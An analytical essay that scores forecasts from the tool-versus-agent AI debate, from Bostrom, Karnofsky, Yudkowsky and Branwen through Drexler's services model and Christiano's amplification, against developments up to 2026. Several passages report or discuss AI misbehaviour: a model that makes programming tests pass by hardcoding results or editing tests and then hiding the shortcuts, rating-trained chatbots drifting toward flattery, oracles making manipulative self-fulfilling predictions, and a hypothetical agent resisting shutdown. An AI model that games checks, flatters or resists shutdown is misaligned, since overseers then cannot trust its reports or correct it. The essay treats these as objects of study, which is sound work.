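The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its usual vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace summarised three of his four types in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of possibly very distant goals. The fourth type, the tool, is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". A reader quotes this definition from Bostrom in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 16*.

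The types overlap. A pocket calculator is already a narrow oracle. Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, a user can order a genie to answer a question, and an oracle can supply blueprints for someone else to follow. Grace suggested sorting the types by how far the machine acts on preferences and how much say people keep while it works.

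By these definitions, a typical coding agent of 2026 is a genie. A programmer gives it a command, it works for minutes or days, and then it waits. Many can also describe a plan before carrying it out, an option Bostrom considered for genies. In everyday use, "agent" covers both genies and sovereigns, so readers could learn little about sovereigns from a forecast that AI would be an agent, even if the forecast was right about genies.

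### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky argued for tool AI in a long critique of the Singularity Institute that he published in May 2012. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere.

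Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by one line of a program. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays the action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Programmers could therefore build a tool by leaving out the execution step, if it can be separated from the calculation.

He distinguished this tool, which had no goals and so needed no confinement, from the oracle that the institute's writers discussed, which was usually a confined machine with goals of its own. He concluded that tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of general AI, since practically all software could already run this way and software kept becoming better than people at new things. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

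Karnofsky accepted that some people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He also thought that a tool could gradually gain freedom to collect data, as experience showed which steps of human review were safe to skip. That is close to how people now use coding agents, which commonly ask before running a command and let the user approve some kinds of command in advance.

Karnofsky had sketched a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that such a tool sounds simple when described in English but contains four parts nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find a good plan without checking every possible plan, and one to explain the result.

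Finding the plan was harder than the comparison with Google Maps implied. Researchers took about thirty years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves and then to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To do better than humanity on problems like this, a machine has to invent its own methods and write its own programs.

Explaining the advice was no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reason was a search through billions of positions. People who can't check the reasons have to take the advice on trust. Designers could instead reward explanations that people find satisfying, but then the machine may earn the reward by changing the listener. One reader imagined asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A machine scored on the cost and on the patient's reaction might do best by persuading the patient that treatment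 was hopeless.

Yudkowsky also disputed that most software advises people. Computers move data around their memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for approval. Factory robots and trading programs also act rather than advise. People notice the software that communicates with them, but it is a small part of all software. He argued that tool AI would need much the same expertise as a safe agent and that few researchers had ever thought it the obvious design, though he didn't claim it was impossible.

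### Branwen's case for agents

Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates from 2016 and has later additions, some of which cite work from 2022. It mainly argues that agents are worth more to their users than tools and that they learn better.

The first argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. Branwen's example is a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay. Speeding up the program can make trading at most twice as fast.

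The same arithmetic applies to programming. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and one hour to check it. An agent that writes it instantly cuts the total from nine hours to one, all of it spent checking. As the machine improves, its users gain more by dropping the check. Branwen recounts that in chess contests between teams made up of people and computers, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the machines' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

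Users also want the result more than the advice, as when a driver asks for directions in order to arrive. Even Google Maps is less passive than Karnofsky made it sound, because drivers change the traffic by following its routes, and Google adjusts the product according to how people respond.

The argument about learning is more original. Branwen treats many steps in learning and reasoning as actions, such as choosing which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. A system that can learn to make these choices well should outperform one that can't.

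A program that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where "safe" turns into "unsafe", to within 0.001. With labelled examples at random places, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose each place to test, it can halve the remaining range every time, and ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The advantage is much smaller on many real problems, but AlphaGo also improved this way. It first learned to predict human moves from a fixed collection of games, then became superhuman by playing games of its own and reaching positions that no person had recorded.

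Branwen adds a short proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can do everything a tool does and can also act, so it can learn not to act where acting is useless. The proof assumes enough data and time to learn this, and Branwen admits that such training can need much more computing. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, considers what a tool would advise. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all the user's resources, including the AI itself, which is one of the most useful. An honest tool might therefore recommend that the user let it act.

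### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

An oracle that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. If it predicts that a share will rise and people buy the share as a result, their buying may make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. People ask it about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit. Usually the oracle shuts down without any reward, and people then read its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system stores it, waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

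The oracle can earn a reward only on the occasions when it has no readers, so it gains nothing by influencing them. In symbols, if *o* is the answer and *F* the real figure, the reward can be

−*I* × (*F* − *o*)²,

where *I* is 1 when nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where the prediction stayed secret.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies, whose profits without a published prediction ran from 0 to 25. When investors saw a prediction, the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, publishing a prediction of 6 leads to a profit of

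0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could do better by answering 10.5. Publishing that answer would raise the company's profit from 6 to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, a 75% increase, which would make the prediction exactly right. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, the profit when nobody reads its prediction. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because publishing them changed the profits.

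The design works only for questions that somebody can settle later without having read the oracle's answer. To find out whether a treatment works, for example, people must test it themselves whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed an oracle that chooses from a short list of permitted answers.

### How language models came by a similar property

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, restated the idea in ordinary machine-learning terms. The essential step is to train a system on correct answers that its predictions can't affect. This can be done by hiding some predictions until events have settled the answer, or by using questions whose answers already exist.

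Pretraining on text prevents a model from reducing its error by influencing the outcome it predicts, although nobody designed it as a safety measure. When a model predicts the next word of a newspaper article from 2015, its output can't change that word, so it can reduce its error only by predicting better. Nobody reads the prediction either, and the calculation that adjusts the weights has no term for what a reader might do.

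In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Steven Byrnes, who then wrote about AI safety in his spare time, proposed training a general AI entirely by having it predict missing parts of fixed data, then locking its weights and using it only to answer questions. It would not ask follow-up questions, request more data or run simulations. For example, a user could ask how a person might design a better solar cell in a world without such AIs, and a wrapper program would turn the question into a gap for the model to fill.

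Byrnes got much right a year before GPT-3. Developers pretrain models by prediction and lock their weights, and a prompt is a wrapper of the kind he described. But they also added training by reward and gave the models tools to do nearly everything he had ruled out. He had called an AI built purely by prediction a real possibility but far from certain, and listed adding a little reinforcement learning at the end as an open question.

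Reinforcement learning removes the protective property because the model's output helps produce the result that earns the reward. If the reward is a person's rating, it depends on how the answer affected that person. Flattery that raises ratings becomes more common, even if nobody wanted it and no part of the program represents it as a goal. A chatbot trained on people's ratings is nearly the reverse of a counterfactual oracle, because it is rewarded for answers that somebody read, or by a reward model that imitates such readers.

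Replacing the reader with an automatic check doesn't restore the property if the model can affect the check. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a programming test pass by returning the expected value directly or by changing the test. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this report. Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, so the choice of example isn't neutral.

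Fixed text gives weaker protection than the counterfactual oracle was meant to. Byrnes soon became less confident of this part of his argument, and in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) he described how a predictor in an interactive setting could start to give manipulative answers if its model of the world included the effects of those answers. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a slower route through the web, which exists because the data is fixed during each training run but changes between runs. A chatbot explains a formula well, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on them. The computation that produced the explanation then predicts the new text well, so training strengthens it.

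A third limit applies even if the data never changes. Much human text records people pursuing goals, sometimes dishonestly, and a model that predicts text well can continue such text. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), published almost three months before ChatGPT, found that the categories of oracle, tool and agent fitted GPT models badly. The models didn't seem to pursue any overall goal, but a suitable prompt could make them act as if they did. Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for influencing its readers, but the model still learns from that text how people influence each other.

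### From answering to acting

Which type fits best depends on the year. To get an answer from a base model, which had only been pretrained, a user had to phrase the question so that the answer was the most likely continuation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, *Simulators* describes these models as neither agents, genies nor oracles. That is accurate about the mechanism, but in use the models resembled oracles more than any other type on Bostrom's list.

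| Period | What the leading language models did | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to late 2022 | Continued text, which users could turn into answers | Oracle, loosely |
| Late 2022 to 2024 | Answered questions and wrote to order, with tools as an extra | Oracle, with some work as a genie |
| 2025 and 2026 | Used tools to finish long tasks, after training to do so | Genie |

People immediately tried to turn the models into agents. Branwen recalls that in June 2020, within weeks of gaining access to GPT-3, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. But the companies' main products remained question-answering systems for several more years. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, and Google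 announced one that could learn a task from a single demonstration. Companies also changed how they trained the models, making tool use part of reinforcement learning.

The same network can still either give advice or act as an agent. Without a scaffold to run its commands, a 2026 model can only produce text, and a person has to decide what to do with it. Karnofsky was therefore right that choosing an action and executing it can be separate steps. Today the scaffold handles the execution. He didn't foresee that developers would train the model on the results of its actions, which makes it a better agent and gives it habits that remain when someone uses it only for advice.

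| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a general AI can run as a tool | Hit | A chatbot without a scaffold leaves actions to the user |
| Karnofsky: the tool should be the default picture | Partial | It fits the first products much better than those of 2025 and 2026 |
| Karnofsky: the AI scores its options and displays the scores clearly | Miss | Models write advice, but the network contains no readable list of scored options |
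| Yudkowsky: people will struggle to check the advice | Hit | Human raters often accept answers that are fluent but wrong |
| Branwen: users will prefer systems that act | Hit | Every leading company sells agents |
| Branwen: choosing how long to compute and what to consult improves results | Hit | Chains of thought and tools both do this |
| Branwen: systems that choose their own training data learn better | Partial | Models learn from their own attempts, but mostly on data and problems that people or other programs select |

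Branwen's point about computation still counts despite the doubts over dating, because the latest work cited in that passage is from 2021. It is the most impressive entry in the table. In 2016 people could already see that a machine that acts might be valuable, and DeepMind was training game-playing agents. Fewer people expected that a network would answer questions better if it could decide how long to work on each one.

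Karnofsky also took a risk in expecting general AI to be a tool, since Yudkowsky's reply shows that leading AI researchers in 2012 did not share that view. For the first years of useful language models, his view was the better guide. Someone who believed it would have been less surprised by ChatGPT than someone who expected the first general systems to be goal-driven agents. By 2026, Branwen's view had become the better guide.

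An older argument of Yudkowsky's was less accurate. In a post that Karnofsky quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick answers out of an enormous number of possibilities. GPT-3 acquired its knowledge without planning, because people chose the text and the training procedure adjusted the weights. Branwen similarly wrote that oracles remained mostly hypothetical because nobody knew how to specify the right goal for one, but training a model to predict text produced a usable oracle without such a goal.

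### The cauldron

Forum users tried to settle the dispute in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023). One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI so early, but thought Branwen was ultimately winning because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. That judgment was fair in 2023, and developments over the next three years strengthened it.

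Another user raised a subject that neither side had predicted well. In 2017 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain why goals are hard to specify. A machine is told to fill a cauldron. If it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it never has a reason to stop, because adding a little more water always makes success slightly more certain. It floods the room and resists anyone who tries to switch it off.

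The forum user asked whether anyone doubted that a robot running a language model could fill the cauldron when told to, without flooding the room, and stop on request. ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with this sort of common sense. If the story had been right about how hard it is to give a general system an ordinary goal, GPT-4 should have made many foolishly literal mistakes, but it mostly didn't. A reply attributed this to training, since a model that has learned to imitate human writing has also learned that "fill the cauldron" usually means to fill it enough and then stop.

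The older literature was more wrong about where a system's goals would come from than about whether it would be an oracle, a tool or an agent. Soares and Yudkowsky pictured an agent whose programmers write down a quantity for it to maximise. Language models instead receive instructions in ordinary language, and are trained on a great deal of text about how people follow instructions. Byrnes came closer in 2019, when he expected a model trained on human writing to pick up human norms automatically and to suggest the kind of cure for a disease that people would want.

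Other users thought the relief was premature. One pointed out that a model could also learn deception from its training text. Another wrote that none of it would matter if somebody trained a system to pursue one simple goal relentlessly. The cheating on programming tests in 2025 gives these objections some support. A model that rewrites a test to make it pass meets the measure without achieving its purpose, as in the flooded room, but the cause is different. People using Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it sometimes put its shortcuts where they were hard to find, which suggests that it could distinguish those shortcuts from what they wanted. It had learned the meaning of the instruction from text, and reward training had then favoured passing the test.

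### How much ability comes from prediction

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that intelligence and agency are separable. The intelligence, he wrote, comes mainly from training a very large model to predict fixed data, and developers can then add a light "adapter" to turn the model into a chatbot or a trading agent. He put prediction's share of the training compute at 99.9% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In reply to a question about Branwen's essay, he wrote that he didn't doubt that people would build useful agents.

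His reason was that prediction provides far more feedback for the same amount of computation. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 corresponds to about 2.5 bits per token, so a text of 10,000 tokens contains about 25,000 bits that the model failed to predict and might partly learn from. If a model instead writes a 10,000-token solution and learns only whether the answer was right, it gets at most one bit. It also has to write the whole solution first, and an agent has to wait for the world to respond. Byrnes recalls that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had made the same point by comparing prediction to a cake, training on labelled examples to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry.

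Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since 2023. DeepSeek's experiment with pure reinforcement learning, published in January 2025, used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. That is a little under 4% of the 2.7 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying network. By the end of 2025, the company was using more than a tenth as much compute for later training as for pretraining. In July 2025, the American company xAI said that it ran reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If that means the two stages used equal amounts of compute, training on prediction accounted for only about half of the total.

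Shares of compute are a poor measure of ability, though. The 4% of compute that DeepSeek spent on reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 15.6% to 71.0%, so reinforcement learning added 55 of the 71 points. But without pretraining, the network would almost never have found a correct answer, and so would have had no successes to learn from. By that count, all 71 points depended on prediction. Averaging the two counts gives prediction about 43 points and reinforcement learning about 28. On this measure, "most ability" still comes from prediction, but far less than 99.9% of it.

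The training method explains why neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning is enough alone. DeepSeek's procedure compares a group of answers to the same problem. In a group of eight, a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 74% chance of at least one correct answer. A model that solves it once in ten thousand attempts has a chance below 0.1%, and it learns nothing about getting the answer right from a group with no correct answers. Pretraining therefore determines which problems reinforcement learning can start on. As the model improves, it begins to solve slightly harder problems and can learn from those too, so it can end up well beyond what the base model does reliably.

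The evidence from 2026 shows a larger role for reward but doesn't give a percentage. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each domain before combining them into DeepSeek-V4, and Cursor's coding model kept improving through rewards after its release. Reward did more than lightly adapt these models, but both companies started from a network that had learned by prediction, and no leading developer has shown that it can do without one. Branwen had allowed for this, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" while defending it as a way to learn control.

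Barak was therefore right about where the general knowledge comes from, and Branwen was right that acting on problems would make the system more intelligent as well as more useful. How much each contributes to the strongest agents is still an open question. To measure it, a closed laboratory would have to run the same model on the same long tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and publish the compute used for each stage.

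## Did general ability come from many systems working together?

The general ability of the 2026 systems comes mainly from single large networks. Companies now run many copies of a network on one job, which adds speed and sometimes quality, but each copy is already general on its own. In 2019 Eric Drexler expected general ability to come from a growing collection of specialised systems, which is close to the reverse. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed splitting a hard question among copies of one model and training a new model to give their combined answer.

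### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people already made and used AI. Developers built systems to perform tasks such as translation, and customers used them as services. Drexler expected the range of services to grow until it covered everything people can do and more. He had shared parts of the text since December 2016 and published the whole in January 2019, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2.

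His collection counts as general because one of its services develops new services. If a customer needs something that no existing system can do, that service builds a system for it. The collection can therefore take on any task, even if no single member can. Drexler wrote in his slides for a workshop that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services and AGI for artificial general intelligence.

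Drexler defended specialisation by comparing AI with companies. A firm that builds chemical plants needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, which have little in common. People learn these skills separately and in parallel, and the manager who coordinates the work needs to know only a little of each. Drexler thought that merging such tasks in one opaque system would gain almost nothing, because the system would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

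A collection of thousands of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, and choosing the service whose vector is closest in direction to the task's. For vectors of length 1, the usual measure of closeness is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If a task is (0.8, 0.6), a translation service is (1, 0) and a coding service is (0, 1), the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the task goes to translation. Real vectors have up to thousands of entries, but the search is fast. Drexler cited a method that could find the 100 nearest of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products.

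The report also describes how AI could speed up its own development without the self-rewriting machine that many writers had imagined. Drexler argued that AI research consists of tasks, such as choosing network designs and testing them, and that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too. Each improved tool helps researchers build the next one. In 2019 programs were already searching for better network layouts, although people still had to decide where the programs should search.

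Drexler saw "no compelling, practical motivation" for building a self-modifying general agent if services could do all this. He still thought people would probably build one unless somebody stopped them, because many had dreamed of it for so long.

### How the services claims turned out

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. He wrote that its abstract picture of AI development still fitted reality quite well, though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The table shows his verdicts next to the scores for late 2026.

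| Claim from 2019 | Drexler in 2023 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ability comes from combining narrower systems | He had expected specialised systems, but one model provides many services | Miss | One pretrained network translates, writes code and reads images |
| Putting general ability into one system adds complexity for little reward | Language models undercut this significantly, but not decisively | Miss | Every leading company builds such a system |
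| AI speeds up AI research without any system rewriting itself | Consistent with events so far | Hit | Models write code and training examples for their successors |
| A self-modifying general agent offers no compelling value | General agents are easier to reach than he thought, and likely | Partial | General agents sell well, but they don't modify themselves |
| Systems learn during development and stay fixed in use | Language models reinforce the distinction | Hit | Weights stay fixed within a version |
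| Developers can train models of human approval, partly from text | This has happened | Hit | Reward models and language models both do this |
| Software matches each task to one of many services | Stable patterns of delegation fit better | Partial | Routers do this inside networks, but there is no large market of services behind them |

The first row matters most because it concerns the source of general ability. Drexler wrote in 2019 that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system "could even mean" across all human knowledge. He pointed out that networks for recognising faces, playing Go and translating French were all different, and he would have been surprised if one design were best for all of them. The transformer, which was already a year and a half old, may still not be the best design for every task, but it was good enough at most of them that a company gained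 more by training one network on everything than by training a separate network for each task.

In the same chapter, however, Drexler pointed to a 2017 translation model that had thousands of small expert networks and a router that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. He expected the incentives for this kind of division to grow. Most large models now use this layout, which Branwen dismissed a year after Drexler wrote. Drexler anticipated this well, but it doesn't change the result in the first row, because the experts train together, can't work alone, and tend to divide language in ways that don't correspond to fields like chemistry or finance.

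Companies train specialist models but rarely sell them separately. Drexler expected specialists to be combined when a customer brought a task. DeepSeek and the developers of Solar Open 2 instead merge theirs before release, so the customer gets one general network.

Drexler's defence in 2023 was that general models make specialisation easier, because a developer can adapt one to a task with a prompt or some extra training. The model then fills a focused role even though it knows a great deal. His 2019 report partly supports this defence. It argues that a translation service would benefit from broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, so he never thought that a system with a narrow task must have narrow knowledge. But the defence changes the report's explanation of general ability, which was that a collection becomes general by having many different members. In the defence, each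 member is already general, and the collection only puts that ability to use.

### What counts as a unified entity

A 2023 forum essay proposed an update to Drexler's model that explains in economic terms why the specialised systems didn't appear. Its author had understood Drexler's report to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. If each model cost $1 trillion, twenty tasks would cost $20 trillion. A company could instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task, for a total of about $1.02 trillion. Because nearly all of this expense comes before the first task is automated, many tasks would be automated at around the same time, and only a few companies could afford to supply the general model.

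The essay's author still expected some specialisation, because a large general model is expensive to run and a smaller one may be good enough for translation. Someone who knew Drexler replied that Drexler had never predicted many competing developers and could easily imagine the whole collection of services housed on one floor of DeepMind's building.

The main dispute was over a sentence crediting Drexler with predicting "millions of AIs" instead of a single giant system acting as one entity. One commenter called the claim false. The commenter argued that millions of copies of GPT-4 were running, but that everybody had expected copies, including Yudkowsky, whose picture of a single powerful AI Drexler was arguing against. The copies had the same memories, mostly the same values, and no internal factions. The commenter added that Drexler had described separate parts that people could combine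 like products in an economy, whereas there were now three big laboratories with three big models.

The author answered that GPT-4 was nothing like a unified entity in the intended sense. Each copy did a limited job for a user, much as a service would, and the copies did not plot together or pursue long-term goals. The commenter then accused the author of switching between a bold claim, that AI consists of many systems that differ in their values, knowledge and makers, and a safe one, that AI is not literally one gigantic brain.

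The accusation is fair for scoring purposes. If "millions of AIs" means many running copies, the claim is true but earns no credit, because nobody disputed it. If it means many different systems, informed people disputed it, and it is mostly wrong. The author also uses it to make a claim about behaviour, that the copies don't act together towards a goal of their own. That was true of GPT-4, but it would be just as true of a single copy, so it can't show that general ability came from a collection of systems.

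Another participant warned against crediting Drexler with correct predictions, such as the continued use of deep learning, without asking who had predicted otherwise. By that standard, Drexler and Yudkowsky each did better on a different question. Expecting one general system would have better prepared a reader for GPT-4's range, but reading Drexler would have better prepared them for a system that came from an ordinary development process, stopped learning when it went on sale and had no project of its own.

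### Christiano's amplification

Between 2016 and 2018, Christiano developed a proposal for training AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides training signals into three kinds. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is being driven well. But nobody can reliably tell from two designs for a city's transit system which will serve it better, and waiting ten years to find out is too slow for training.

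They propose letting a person work with several copies of the current model. The person splits the question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. For the transit system, one copy might compare construction costs while others estimate delays or look for groups of passengers a design serves badly. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer without the intermediate questions. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round, so the person can ask them harder sub-questions.

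In their simplest experiment, a rule sends each number to another. For example, 1 goes to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, and 2 to 5. The question is where 1 ends up after four steps. At first the model has learned nothing, but the questioner may look up single steps.

1. In the first round, the questioner handles two-step questions. To find where 1 goes in two steps, it looks up 1 → 3 and 3 → 6 and answers 6. From many such examples, the model learns to answer two-step questions immediately.
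2. In the second round, the questioner splits the four-step question into two two-step questions. One copy answers that 1 goes to 6, and another that 6 goes to 5. The combined answer is 5, and the model learns to give it in one go.

Three more rounds of doubling bring the total to 32 steps. A procedure that split the question into single steps each time would need 32 lookups, while the trained model answers directly. The saving can grow much larger with more rounds. If a person can consult two copies of the model in every round, the model imitates one person after the first round, a team of three after the second, seven after the third and 1,023 after the tenth.

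AlphaGo Zero learned in a way similar to amplification. Its search used the network many times to find a better move than the network would have picked alone, and training then taught the network to pick that move without searching. But in AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go also determined who had won, whereas in amplification the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines answers.

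Mistakes can build up for the same reason. Suppose the model gets 99% of two-step questions right, and a longer answer is right only if all the two-step answers it depends on are right. A four-step answer, which depends on two of them, is then right 98% of the time, and a 32-step answer, which depends on sixteen, is right 85% of the time. In the experiments, the model kept practising the easier questions while it learned the harder ones, which kept this build-up small.

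Christiano and colleagues tried five artificial tasks of this kind, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

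These results show that the training loop can be stable, but they provide little evidence about whether people can split real questions, because the experiments used a short hand-written program instead of a person. The paper acknowledges this limitation. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei described it as preliminary and said that later versions would probably use feedback from people.

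### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the missing assumption, that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member sees only a small part of it. It called this idea factored cognition. The tests used human volunteers and no machine learning. Each volunteer stood in for a copy of a model that is given only one sub-question.

Ought (2018) built two web applications for this. In Mosaic, participants answered a question by asking further questions, which went to other people. Ought left that structure out of Relay to see what methods people would invent. In games of this type, one person works on a programming or mathematics problem for perhaps ten minutes, then passes notes to a stranger, who continues. Groups found it hard to solve mathematics problems this way, and an organiser of one trial couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems,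 the teams or the software.

During 2019 Ought switched from solving problems to checking solutions. By then more than 60 people were contributing over 150 hours a week. Ought (2020) reported an experiment using arguments about film reviews. Each argument supported a claim about a review, such as that the critic admired the acting, with further claims and quotations. Each participant saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound.

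People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling whether it was true. Judgments were better than chance across a range of settings when the argument was split into one or two levels of supporting claims, because false claims often depended on at least one step that looked implausible on its own. So a group can detect some bad arguments without any member reading one in full. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even when the argument had only a few steps.

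That disagreement becomes a bigger problem as arguments get longer. Suppose people have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, independent of the others, and one rejection is enough to defeat an argument. An argument of five sound steps would then fail 41% of the time. Deeper trees give people more chances to catch real errors, but also more chances to reject sound steps.

Ought's results are weak evidence against amplification, because its trees were tiny compared with those Christiano had in mind and its participants were people with limited time. Defenders of the scheme made a similar point, arguing that it could work even if no group of volunteers ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook this way. Ought also tried to get language models to do the splitting, and in 2019 reached 30% accuracy on a set of complicated questions about facts on the web. Splitting is the part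 that has improved the most since then, and a 2026 model splits up a software project without anybody showing it how.

### From sub-questions to chains of thought and subagents

Amplification looks like a precursor to the long chains of thought and teams of agents in today's systems. All three break a problem into steps, but they differ in the information available at each step and in what the model learns from.

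| | Amplification | Training on chains of thought | Delegation among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the problem | A person, and later a model that imitates the person | The model as it writes | The lead model |
| What each part can see | Its own sub-question and a few relevant facts | All the earlier steps | Its instructions and whatever it looks up |
| Source of the training signal | The combined answer | A check of the final answer | Mostly checks of finished work |
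| What remains in use | One model that answers at once | A model that writes out its steps every time | A lead model and its subagents |

Companies took the other route because answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, as the third row shows. Developers can reward correct answers there without needing a person to define a good answer through sub-questions. Christiano and his colleagues called the training signal for such problems trivial to generate. They intended amplification for all other problems. Developers still depend on people's ratings, or on models that imitate those ratings, for many of these.

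Chains of thought also had the advantage in the second row. A model that can read all its earlier steps can notice when two of them contradict each other, but a copy that sees only one sub-question can't. Splitting a long document among copies seemed unavoidable with a context window as short as GPT-3's, but a 2026 model can often read the whole document.

Today's delegation is closer to amplification in structure, but it is much coarser. A lead model hands out a few large jobs, such as studying all the code for gift cards, whereas Christiano's scheme could involve thousands of small questions. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies fall somewhere between the two.

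Three of Christiano's claims can be scored. The paper's suggestion that a capable model might take over the work of finding useful sub-questions is a hit. Its key assumption, that a coordinated group of copies does better than one copy, is a partial hit because it holds for some kinds of work and fails for others. Its central proposal was to train a model on the combined answers until it could handle questions beyond human judgement. This remains open because no leading developer has shown that it works on such questions. Christiano proposed it as a plan and never forecast that companies would adopt it.

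### What teams of agents add

In June 2025 Anthropic described the multi-agent system behind its research product. Claude Opus 4 planned the search, wrote instructions for several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and combined what they found. When asked to list the board members of every information technology company in a large stock index, the system could divide the companies among the Sonnet 4 copies, while a single agent searched them one by one and failed. On Anthropic's own set of research questions, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone.

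The team also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reported that a single agent used about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from reading more, which a single agent could also do until its context filled up.

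In December 2025, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams comparable budgets. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task from the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent.

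Suppose, for example, that an agent has a fixed budget of 100,000 tokens. If a lead agent keeps 20,000 for planning and combining results, five subagents get 16,000 each. This works well if the job has five separate parts, but if every part requires the same 30,000 tokens of background, no subagent has enough tokens to read it all.

The comparison also found that errors grew 17.2-fold relative to a single agent in teams whose members worked independently and never checked one another, against 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given job as models improve, though people will also give the models bigger jobs.

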